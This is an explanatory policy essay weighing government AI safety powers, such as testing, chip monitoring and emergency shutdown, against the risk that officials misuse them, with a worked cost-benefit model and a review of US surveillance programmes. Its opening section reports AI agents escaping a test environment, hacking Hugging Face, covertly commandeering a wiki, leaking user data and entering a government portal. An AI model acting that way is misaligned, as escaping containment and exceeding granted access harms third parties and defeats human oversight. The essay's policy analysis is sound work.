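# When fear of misuse justifies refusing governments AI safety powers: what evidence should decide

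## What is being decided when an AI safety power is refused for fear of misuse?

An AI safety power is a legal authority to inspect, test, restrict, block or shut down AI systems, or the computing hardware they run on, in order to prevent serious harm. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed several such powers in 2026. Some opponents think the powers would not work. Others accept that they might work but fear that officials could misuse them. An official who can shut down a dangerous AI model can also shut down one that is merely inconvenient, and inspectors who enter a company to look for danger may find uses for whatever else they see there. Refusing a power for this reason means going without protection now because somebody may misuse the power later. Whether that is sensible is largely a question of fact.

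### The incidents behind the demand

In July 2026 a group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700 and lists the incidents disclosed afterwards. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked the images of 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems during tests, and Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

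These were real losses of control, though well short of a catastrophe. LawAI judges that today's systems can hack into technology companies but are not yet willing or able to, say, black out the American Northeast. Even so, six in ten US adults in a September poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half said that development should pause (cited in Frazier, 2026, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*).

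Legislators moved quickly, partly because some had proposals ready. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach appeared on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Two members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill, Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), two days later. The printed draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's account appeared, so the breach explains the bill's timing better than its content.

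Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, as Roll Call noted in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so AI was left to state laws and general statutes. Much of that law acts after the damage. In late September an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, a suit that OpenAI calls meritless. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley proposed ordinary liability: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu (2026) reported both in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The case for AI safety powers, however, rests on harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

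### The powers, from reporting to shutdown

Reporting duties are the least intrusive of these powers. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, by default every three months. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but an incident counts only if it involves death or bodily injury, a catastrophe (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage), or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach probably did not count.

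Testing before release goes further, because the government, or an evaluator it accepts, gets access to a model before customers do. American companies have agreed to this, though no law requires it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. An executive order, EO 14409, formalized the voluntary arrangement. The policy writer Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, defines which models the scheme covers, and that the government has four weeks to decide on each one. California is considering a different version, in which independent verifiers would work inside the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

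Monitoring AI chips would affect anyone who owns the hardware, not just developers. A 2024 draft federal bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed a registry of high-performance AI hardware and would have made it a crime to buy, sell or transport even one covered chip without the right form. This description comes from a hostile account, Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, and the draft had no congressional sponsor when it appeared.

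A blocking order lets a government keep a model off the market or take it away from people who already use it. Anthropic has proposed a law that would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The law would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic is one of the few companies it would bind.

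Emergency shutdown is the most far-reaching of these powers. The US bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down a model after an incident such as a loss of control. In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed "last-resort powers" for a minister to direct the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems inside them.

This ranking is rough because each power has mild and severe versions. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that a shutdown can mean disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre. Disconnecting one chip affects far fewer people than a national chip registry would.

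### The sequence critics fear

The fear of misuse has four parts. A legislature grants a power for one purpose, such as stopping a model that has escaped. Officials later use it for another, such as pressing a company to drop a customer the government dislikes. This second use does harm. Once it has begun, courts, voters and later governments find it hard to stop.

The second link is repurposing, which means using a power for an end other than the one given when it was granted, whether or not the text allows it. Researchers often call gradual repurposing function creep. Some repurposing is harmless. Few people would mind if an inspector checking whether an AI model helps with biological weapons also noticed an unlocked server, though that goes beyond the original purpose. The argument for refusal needs all four links, and each one lowers the probability of the whole sequence. If each of the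 last three is as likely as not, given the links before it, that probability is one in eight. This might still be far too high for a harm that lasts a generation.

Leicht gives the fullest version of the sequence for AI, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Companies comply with informal government requests because they fear something worse and worry about their own products. The intelligence agencies come to see each model first. Officials can then delay a release without forbidding it, by dragging out the tests and calling back on Monday instead of Friday. Other departments add restrictions for their own reasons, such as preventing model theft or misuse, and each restriction looks sensible when it is introduced. As early signs, Leicht cites the administration stopping Anthropic from widening access to one of its programmes and telling OpenAI to hold back a series of models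 for a while.

### Three routes from one purpose to another

The most visible route is open extension by law. A legislature votes to add purposes to a power, or an agency adds them under rulemaking powers the legislature gave it. The Kill Switch bill, for instance, would have the Secretary update by rule, every year, the definitions of the companies and technologies it covers. Opponents can see an extension coming and fight it. The original grant also matters least on this route, because a majority willing to extend a power could often have created it from scratch.

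Officials may instead stretch existing law, as has already happened with AI. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest in time, so it cut off everybody. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The department relied on export-control law. *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of that law to restrict the mere use of a model.

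Lawyers disagreed about whether the text of the export rules supported the order. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the rules did not support it. They apply when someone "releases" controlled technology, and handing over a compiled program does not count as releasing the technology inside it, although a patient engineer might extract some. The essay said access to a model should be treated the same way, even though a rival could train a copy on its answers. Rozenshtein had suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology, but the essay replied that the order named the models and no particular answers.

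The government never published the order, and it lifted the ban after several weeks, according to the think tank CEPA. The episode is good evidence that officials will use an old, broad statute at short notice. It is weaker evidence of repurposing, because export controls have always served the stated aim of national security, though here their reach grew. No federal AI safety statute was in force at the time, so a refusal by Congress to pass one would not have prevented the ban.

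The third route is unlawful use, in which an official does what the law forbids and relies on secrecy or slow courts. The closest AI example is still an allegation. The US defence department threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* described that power as reserved for firms, such as Huawei, that foreign adversaries control. Anthropic went to court over the blacklisting.

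The routes to misuse need different defences. Drafting a power tightly makes it harder to stretch, but does little to stop a legislature from expanding it or an official from ignoring the law.

### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature can refuse a power that turns out to be needed, or grant one that officials then abuse. The hardest case is a power that is needed but would be abused, because either choice does damage. So proof that abuse is likely does not settle the decision by itself, and neither does proof that the danger is real.

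Either error, refusing a power that was needed or granting one that is abused, may be correctable. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill containing an AI "kill switch" in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026 after the rogue-agent incidents, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. California could reconsider because the failures in between were survivable. If the first serious failure had been a catastrophe, it would have been too late to reconsider. The use of a granted power can also be temporary, as with the June order, which shut down two models for weeks and then ended, but an abuse that entrenched the people committing it would be harder to end.

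A feared slippery slope is therefore a prediction, and it needs evidence like any other. Reason's attack on the 2024 draft rests mainly on the text, including a clause that let the agency's head update rules but made it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them. The text is useful evidence about the fourth link, whether misuse would be hard to undo, but weak evidence of how often officials with such powers use them for other purposes. Leicht describes a mechanism and some early steps, and he is confident that tighter state control is coming. But he also observes that such moves "often get half-reverted", with some part usually remaining. This can be checked by listing the interventions and seeing what remains of each a year later. Advocates of the powers need the same kind of evidence, because the step from escaped agents to mass death is also a prediction.

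### Refusing, narrowing, delaying, relocating

Some refusals have grounds other than misuse. The British government rejected the kill-switch idea in September 2026, arguing that blocking a model inside Britain would do little while the same systems remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. Safeguards against abuse would not have addressed that objection.

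A legislator who fears abuse has several options short of refusing the power, including narrowing it. The British amendment would have applied in "an AI security or operational emergency", and a legislator could strike out "operational" or confine the power to single AI systems rather than whole data centres. But Feldgoise and colleagues note that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad interventions at once, so the narrowest power might fail in the emergency that people fear most.

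Another choice is to delay the decision. California's order asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Waiting allows time to gather information but leaves a gap in protection in the meantime.

The power can also be given to a different body. In *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, Stan (2026) saw the problem with the Kill Switch bill as who would hold the power, since the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Leicht would divide authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, and likes the model of the US transport accident investigator, which can compel evidence but cannot regulate. If the worry is about who holds a power, moving it may be enough. Outright refusal depends on the stronger claim that even the narrowest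 workable version of the power, held by the best available body, would create more danger than it removed.

### What evidence there is

Several kinds of evidence bear on that claim. Historical counts can show how often governments turned earlier security powers to other uses, and a particular agency's record can show whether it deserves more or less trust than average. Studies of courts, inspectors and sunset clauses (provisions that end a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it) test whether these safeguards worked. Independent reviewers have examined whether intrusive powers achieved what their defenders described, and human rights courts have ruled on how much a state must prove before it interferes with people's rights. Break-even analysis calculates how much harm a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost.

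Most of this material comes from surveillance, counterterrorism and emergency law, because the AI record is only months old. The material fits some AI powers better than others. Reporting and testing resemble surveillance because officials learn secrets and can misuse them for years before anyone outside finds out. A shutdown is closer to an emergency decree because people can see it happen. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, every customer could see that they were gone.

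## How can the two risks be compared without counting anything twice?

To claim that a power would create more danger than it removed is to compare two quantities. In symbols, and over a fixed period such as ten years, a legislature should grant the power if

p × r × L > q × M + C

where

- p is the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody grants the power,
- r is the share of that chance that the power would remove,
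- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens,
- q is the incremental risk of serious abuse, meaning the chance of abuse with the power minus the chance without it,
- M is the loss from that abuse,
- C is the running cost, such as inspectors' salaries and delays to harmless products.

Multiplying a chance by a loss gives an expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions of the same gamble. Any unit works as long as L, M and C all use it. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be five times as bad as the abuse can write the two losses as 100 and 20, or as 5 and 1.

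The method comes from the study of health and safety rules. Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) distinguishes the target risk, which a policy aims to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy itself creates. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) cites official figures that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Judging the passenger airbag requires both figures. For AI, both the harm prevented and the harm caused have to be forecast.

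Wiener's own rule is to make the gap between the risk removed and the risk added as large as possible. This is stricter than the inequality, because a power can satisfy the inequality and still be worse than a narrower version of itself. Engineers could weaken the passenger airbag so that it killed fewer children but saved fewer adults, or they could design a smarter one that did better on both counts. A legislature would likewise have to calculate this gap for each version of a power it could adopt.

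### An invented example

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Over ten years, an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. The power would cut that chance by a fifth. If the government holds the power, there is a 6% chance of serious abuse, which would cause a loss of 20. Running costs are assumed to be zero for now. The power therefore prevents an expected loss of 1.0 but adds an expected loss of 1.2 from abuse, so the legislature should refuse it.

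But the same government might do similar damage with laws it already has. If the chance of serious abuse without the new power is 4%, the power adds only two of the six percentage points, and the expected harm from its abuse is 0.4.

One of the five percentage points in the 5% is the chance that rulers use AI to seize power permanently. A government is unlikely to shut down the system that keeps it in office, so the shutdown power does nothing to reduce that risk. Counting only the other four points lowers the benefit to 0.8. This weakens the case for granting the power, but the comparison still favors it.

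Correcting r for voluntary testing can reverse the answer again. Companies already let the US government test models voluntarily. If the analyst estimated r by comparing compulsory testing with no testing at all, and the voluntary tests would continue without the law, r should include only what the law adds to them. If that is 8% instead of 20%, the benefit drops to 0.32, which is less than 0.4.

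| Step | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss from abuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 5% × 20% × 100 = 1.0 | 6% × 20 = 1.2 | Refuse |
| Charge only the added abuse | 1.0 | 2% × 20 = 0.4 | Grant |
| Take the seizure of power out of p | 4% × 20% × 100 = 0.8 | 0.4 | Grant |
| Credit only the added protection | 4% × 8% × 100 = 0.32 | 0.4 | Refuse |

The correction in the third row is right if the 20% described only accidents and misuse by outsiders, because it should not then have been applied to all five points. But if the 20% was already an average over all five points, including the one the power doesn't affect, the power removes one point in total. Dropping the seizure from p would then require raising r to 25%, and the benefit would stay at 1.0. So p and r must refer to the same set of catastrophes. People who quote the two figures from different sources will often get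 this wrong.

The answer changed twice although L and M stayed the same. This fits what Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree*, where they used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. They therefore disagree about p and r much more than about L. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and the study's three debates (existential risk, jobs and human relationships) did not include abuse of government powers. Still, evidence can change forecasts and causal claims. When nobody can estimate one of the figures, the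 others can be used to calculate how large it would have to be to change the answer.

### One event on both sides

Estimates of p often already include political disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, but warns that these may overlap. It includes harmful human use among the possible causes. A regime that used AI to make itself permanent could plausibly count as disempowerment, so anyone who quotes a probability of AI catastrophe should say whether it covers such regimes.

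Surveillance raises the same difficulty. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how AI chips could be built to report on their own use or to run only with a licence. They list widespread surveillance by autocratic regimes among the dangers that make such mechanisms attractive, but also warn that governments could use badly implemented mechanisms to increase surveillance. Both statements may well be true, but an analyst who counts surveillance in p as a reason for monitoring chips and in q as a reason against it has to say which surveillance each figure covers.

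A safer method is to list each outcome once, in its own row. The row's value is the amount by which the power reduces the outcome's probability, multiplied by the loss the outcome would cause. This value is negative if the power makes the outcome more likely. The power should be granted if the rows add up to more than C.

This layout also makes it easier to see a mistake that taking the seizure out of p could hide. An event can be left out of the sum only if the power neither raises nor lowers its probability. A shutdown power might raise the chance of a permanent seizure by letting rulers switch off their rivals' systems. Suppose that chance rose from 1% to 1.5%. The original estimate classed a seizure as a catastrophe, with a loss of 100, so the extra half a percentage point adds 0.5 to the expected loss. Together with the 0.4 for lesser abuses, that makes 0.9, which is more than the 0.8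 in the third row of the table, so the power should be refused.

### What would have happened anyway

Removing asbestos from a building endangers the workers who do it. Wiener points out that those workers would have faced some risk in any other job, so only the difference between the two risks should count against the clean-up. Analysts call the world without the measure the baseline, and *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, had a chapter on developing one.

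Comparing a country before and after it adopted a power is a poor way to measure the harm the power caused. In hospitals, the sickest patients are more fragile and often need the riskiest treatment, so a patient who gets worse after treatment might have got worse without it. The Harvard researchers whose hospital study Wiener relies on had trained reviewers separate the harm caused by care from the harm caused by illness. Similarly, a government that is already becoming more repressive may both demand new powers and persecute its critics, and some of that persecution would have happened under the old powers.

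For chip monitoring, the size of q is unclear. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a scheme confined to them would not cover phones and home computers. The mechanisms they describe would report information such as how much computation a training run used or where a chip is, which reveals a good deal about a company but much less about its customers. A careless design could reveal more about customers, because so many people's data passes through the same machines. But governments can already get much of that data, for example through court orders to the companies that hold it. An estimate of q therefore depends on what officials could learn from the chips that they can't learn now.

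### Safeguards, costs and benefits

Suppose that a power without court approval would add four points of abuse risk, and that requiring approval halves this to the two points in the example. If an advocate then also halves the 0.4 because a judge must approve every order, the approval requirement is counted twice. A safeguard should be credited twice only when it has two separate effects. A sunset clause, for example, might make abuse less likely and also cut short any abuse that occurred, which would lower both q and M.

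Safeguards can also affect the left side of the inequality. For example, r falls if a judge needs two days to approve the shutdown of an agent that spreads in hours. An advocate can't combine the low abuse risk of a power that requires a judge's approval with the high effectiveness of one that doesn't, because nobody could build a power with both.

Running costs can also be counted twice. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of a rule on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, arguing that the expense would reduce workers' income and so damage their health. It backed down after senators objected, as Rascoff and Revesz recount in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). Wiener regards this type of argument as a translation of ordinary costs into deaths, which is different from a danger that the measure itself creates. Either the compliance bill or the illness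 from lost income might be defensible as an entry on its own, but an analyst who puts the bill in C and then adds the illness counts the same cost twice.

M also depends on whether the harm from later uses of a power is counted gross or net of the good that some of them do. Rascoff and Revesz list many health and safety measures with unplanned benefits. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for instance, cleaned the air and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An AI inspector who reported an unlocked server might likewise save a company's customers from thieves. If later uses of this kind brought a public benefit of 5 for every 20 of harm, M would be 15 and the expected harm from abuse in the example would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. But a benefit counts only if it would not have been achieved by proper means, and few people would let an official's satisfaction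 at silencing a critic offset the critic's loss.

### Worst cases and averages

Comparing the worst case of one risk with the average case of the other can produce almost any answer. Wiener quotes a description of this practice in health regulation, where regulators assume the target risk is as bad as the flimsiest evidence allows, but ignore countervailing risks or accept only what hard evidence proves about them. Both sides of the AI debate can do the same. An advocate of the powers can compare human extinction with an official reading some trade secrets, and a critic can compare permanent dictatorship with a hacked wiki.

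Exaggerating both risks equally would be an improvement, in Wiener's view, but still worse than estimating both evenly. An even estimate already includes the worst cases, weighted by their probability. If nine out of ten serious abuses would each do 10 units of harm and the tenth would be a tyranny doing 110, the average is 20, which is the value of M in the example. A critic who accepts that figure and then objects that the abuse might turn into a tyranny is counting the tyranny twice. An advocate who sets L and then treats extinction as an extra consideration is likewise counting extinction twice.

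Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, found that people feared extremely severe worst-case attacks, but their best estimates were more closely related to the low end of the range they thought possible than to the high end. So a legislator who presented these worst fears as forecasts would misreport what people expect.

### Which way the mistakes lean

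Rascoff and Revesz argue that weighing countervailing risks is biased against regulation because analysts look for those risks but aren't told to look for unplanned benefits. They trace this bias to the method's rise during two deregulatory periods in American politics, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victories of 1994. Assessments of chip monitoring could have the same bias. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chips could reliably report their location, governments would have less need to extend export controls to more countries. A comparison that counts the surveillance but omits this benefit is incomplete.

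One of their cases shows that naming a side effect doesn't establish that it is large. Industry groups challenged tighter US limits on ozone because ozone near the ground screens out some ultraviolet light, so cleaner air might cause more skin cancer and cataracts. A federal appeals court agreed that the environmental regulator had to consider this. The regulator did, judged the harm negligible compared with the health benefits, and in 2001 proposed to keep the standard. Two economists complained that it had given the scientific evidence too little weight, but the dispute was now about how large the harm was.

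Security measures may have the opposite problem, with too little attention paid to their side effects. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, concluded that governments' advance analyses of counterterrorism measures had been seriously incomplete. The White House reviewed the costs and benefits of health and environmental rules, but they found no comparable mechanism for national security. They also noticed that the right tends to favour acting on uncertain evidence against terrorists but oppose it for pollution, while the left tends to do the reverse. AI safety powers could be treated as either regulation or national security. A registry of chips created through ordinary rulemaking would probably face a formal review of its side effects. A national security order, like the unpublished one that cut off two Anthropic models in June, might face none, in which case the advocate's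 errors would be more likely to go unnoticed.

The dispute over unplanned benefits has continued. By 2023 Revesz was in charge of regulatory review at the White House, and the budget office proposed to stop distinguishing "ancillary" effects from direct ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objected that this would change the substance as well as the wording. Years earlier, the same group had itself relied on a side effect when it persuaded a court that fuel-economy rules could make cars less safe. Its objection still has some force for security powers, because a legislature that gave full credit for the benefits of unplanned uses would have a reason to welcome the repurposing that critics want to prevent.

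### Who pays, and whether rights have a price

Expected losses are totals, so they don't show who suffers, and they reflect whether the damage could be undone only through the size of L and M. Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. If both the kind and the people change, they call the result a risk transformation. Abuse of an AI safety power would usually be one, because a catastrophe might kill people of every sort, while the abuse would fall on dissidents, foreigners, an unpopular minority or a company out of favour. Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that nonwhite respondents were more reluctant than white ones to support targeted screening, or to be targeted by it. A legislature could allow for this by giving extra weight to harms to vulnerable people. Doubling the weight raises the 0.4 in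 the example to 0.8, which eliminates the power's advantage in the third row.

It is hard to say how common such shifts are. Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that regulation can simply move a risk from some people to others, and that nobody knew how often it did. Graham and Wiener expected harmful side effects to be more common than helpful ones, partly because officials hear from organised groups and neglect everyone else. Rascoff and Revesz replied that regulation is usually a contest between organised groups on opposite sides, so fewer people go unheard than Graham and Wiener's theory implies. They added that officials have no particular reason to remove benefits to outsiders.

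The reply works better for air pollution than for the abuse of security powers. AI companies can hire lawyers and lobbyists to resist an inspection. But the people officials might later watch or silence with the same power don't yet know they will be targets, and if the misuse is secret they may never find out. That is a good reason to look harder for harms to them, though it isn't evidence that those harms are large.

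Some people object to comparing the risks at all, because they think a government may not trade rights for other benefits. The White House budget office did try to count rights when it asked the public how agencies should estimate the costs of homeland security rules, "including time, convenience, privacy, and economic productivity" (OMB 2003). Including privacy is better than leaving it out, which would value it at zero, though many readers will find it crass to list it beside convenience. The objection is stronger for something like the right not to be imprisoned for one's opinions. On that view no value of M is high enough, because entering any value already concedes that a large enough benefit could outweigh the right.

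A legislature that agrees can rule out every version of a power that would authorise such treatment, and do the calculation for the remaining versions. That settles what the law may permit, but the legislature must still decide how much risk of lawbreaking is tolerable. Every police force brings some risk of wrongful imprisonment, and people who think wrongful imprisonment is absolutely forbidden generally still want a police force. They accept the risk because they believe it is small, or because they expect the courts to correct most of the mistakes, and those are beliefs about q and M.

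## How can anyone tell whether a security power does its job?

In the inequality, r is the share of the danger that a power would remove. Outsiders usually have to take the government's word for the value of r because the evidence is secret, and the officials who hold that evidence also want to keep the power. But a few reviewers in the United States and Britain have read the secret files and examined the operational case for several surveillance powers, meaning the evidence that a power achieves its stated purpose and that less intrusive means would not. Their conclusions ranged from strong approval to a recommendation to end one programme.

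### Twelve success stories about phone records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Each record gave the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not the conversation. The NSA kept the records for five years. When it had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, it could look up that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme to the press in June 2013. Intelligence officials responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which they said surveillance had contributed to a success. But the list covered two programmes, and 42 of the events did not involve the phone records.

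The fullest public examination of the other twelve is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan agency that weighs the need for counterterrorism measures against their harm to privacy and civil liberties. The board had five members in 2014 but lost most of its members in 2025. For this review, the members questioned officials, read classified court opinions and inspectors' reports, and watched a demonstration at the NSA. They let the intelligence agencies check the draft's facts about effectiveness but not its conclusions.

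The Board asked not only whether the programme had some value, but also whether officials could have got comparable results by less intrusive means, and whether anything unique it offered outweighed the harm to privacy. The Board's chairman told Congress that a programme this intrusive needed "a strong showing of efficacy" (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*).

Intelligence work is cumulative, and one tool rarely decides whether a plot succeeds, so the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did not expect phone records to have stopped an attack single-handedly. It sorted the cases by seven kinds of value, counting some under more than one. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about known suspects. In five they suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, in four they supplied leads quickly during an urgent investigation, and in one they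 arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. They never revealed that a known suspect had entered the country, and never directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

Officials most often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when an unknown person in the United States wrote to ask about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, and agents later found bomb components in Queens. Investigators did all of this without the phone records, which produced only one concrete result, a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

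The programme's best case was probably that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between Moalin's phone and a number in Somalia that it associated with al-Shabaab, a terrorist organisation. The tip led the FBI to reopen an old investigation, and in 2013 Moalin and three others were convicted of sending the group money. But Moalin's number had already come up in other FBI investigations. The NSA had also started from a Somali number it already knew, so it might have found the link without collecting everybody's records, though perhaps more slowly.

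The government could also get phone records with a subpoena or a national security letter, which is a written demand that needs no court's permission. Both could take days and usually revealed only a suspect's direct contacts, and phone companies had to keep records for only eighteen months. The NSA's database was therefore faster, went back further and covered more of a suspect's network. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) looked for a case in which one of these advantages had produced a concrete result that officials could not otherwise have achieved, and found none.

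The President's Review Group, a panel appointed by Barack Obama, had reached a similar conclusion in December 2013. In 2012 the NSA had searched for 288 phone numbers or other identifiers, which led to twelve tips to the FBI. The group judged that the information was "not essential to preventing attacks" and that conventional orders could have produced it in time. It was also wary of officials feeling reassured when they found no American contacts, because the programme held only part of the records of a few phone companies and could miss a suspect's calls. This weakens the evidence from the five cases in which PCLOB credited the programme with ruling out an American connection.

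### The two dissents

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, two of the Board's five members, opposed shutting the programme down. Brand thought the majority had used the wrong test, because a preventive tool may not show its full value until the next large plot, when analysts might need to search several companies' records within hours. She would have kept the programme, with tighter limits and regular reviews of whether it was still worth having, until the government had an adequate alternative.

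Brand also thought the data could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. She cited Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, who had written that it would probably have done so. Morell had sat on the President's Review Group that found the phone records inessential. The argument concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, who phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from.

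The PCLOB majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, but it had failed to tell the FBI. The majority's argument seems stronger. Even with the database, an analyst would first have had to decide that the Yemeni number was worth checking, so the database's main advantage would have been speed.

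Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. But she thought the majority had in effect counted only thwarted attacks. A tool that helps investigators set priorities, confirm other intelligence or rule out a threat is also useful, and she wanted the agencies to develop ways to measure this.

She also asked how much privacy people lost to the programme if other tools could do nearly everything it did. This applies the same correction as counting only the abuse a power adds, and the Board should have dealt with it more fully. But two tools can produce the same lead without being equally intrusive. A subpoena for a suspect's records leaves most people's records where they are, while the NSA's database held the records of people whom nobody suspected. Cook replied that people saw less than 0.0001% of individuals' information. The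 disagreement is partly about whether collecting records does harm before anybody reads them.

In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with one that left the records at the phone companies and let the NSA request those within two steps of a suspect. PCLOB reported in 2020, after the NSA had stopped using this version, that it had cost $100 million over about four years. It had twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have, and one of those leads resulted in an investigation. These results suggest that the poor yield of 2014 was not just bad luck, though they don't prove that the original database was useless, because the new version held less.

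### Watching particular foreigners

Later in 2014 the Board judged the other programme on the officials' list much more favourably. That programme operates under a law called Section 702, which lets the NSA collect the emails and calls of particular foreigners outside the United States, with the help of American companies, without a court order for each target. The Board reviewed about 30 cases in which this surveillance gave the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it supported an existing investigation. By a rough count, the cases involved well over 100 arrests. Roughly 40 of the cases involved only foreign countries, and about 15 had some link to the United States.

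The subway plot appears in both reviews. Section 702 surveillance picked up the email to the courier in Pakistan, and PCLOB thought the bombing might have succeeded without it. The investigation is therefore strong evidence for Section 702 but hardly any for the other programme. Officials who cite a foiled plot in support of several powers should say what each contributed.

The Board was less demanding about alternatives this time. A traditional surveillance order requires probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power, and getting one often takes weeks. The Board accepted that such orders might have worked in some cases, but said they would limit how many people the government could target and cause delays in which it might miss important messages. That is plausible in general, but the Board had examined the phone records more closely, publishing an account of several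 cases and asking whether another method would have worked in each. Most of the Section 702 cases were still classified, and the Board discussed alternatives in only about a paragraph. So the evidence that the Section 702 programme was useful is better than the evidence that nothing less intrusive could have replaced it.

The Board's membership had changed by the time it reported on Section 702 again in 2023. None of the five members wanted the programme to lapse. Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the Board, told The Record that all five found the programme valuable and wanted significant reforms.

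### Britain's review of four powers

In 2016 the British Parliament was considering a bill that would give three intelligence agencies explicit bulk powers to intercept communications, obtain communications records from companies, hack devices and hold large sets of personal data. Critics asked for proof that the agencies needed these powers, and the government commissioned a review from David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

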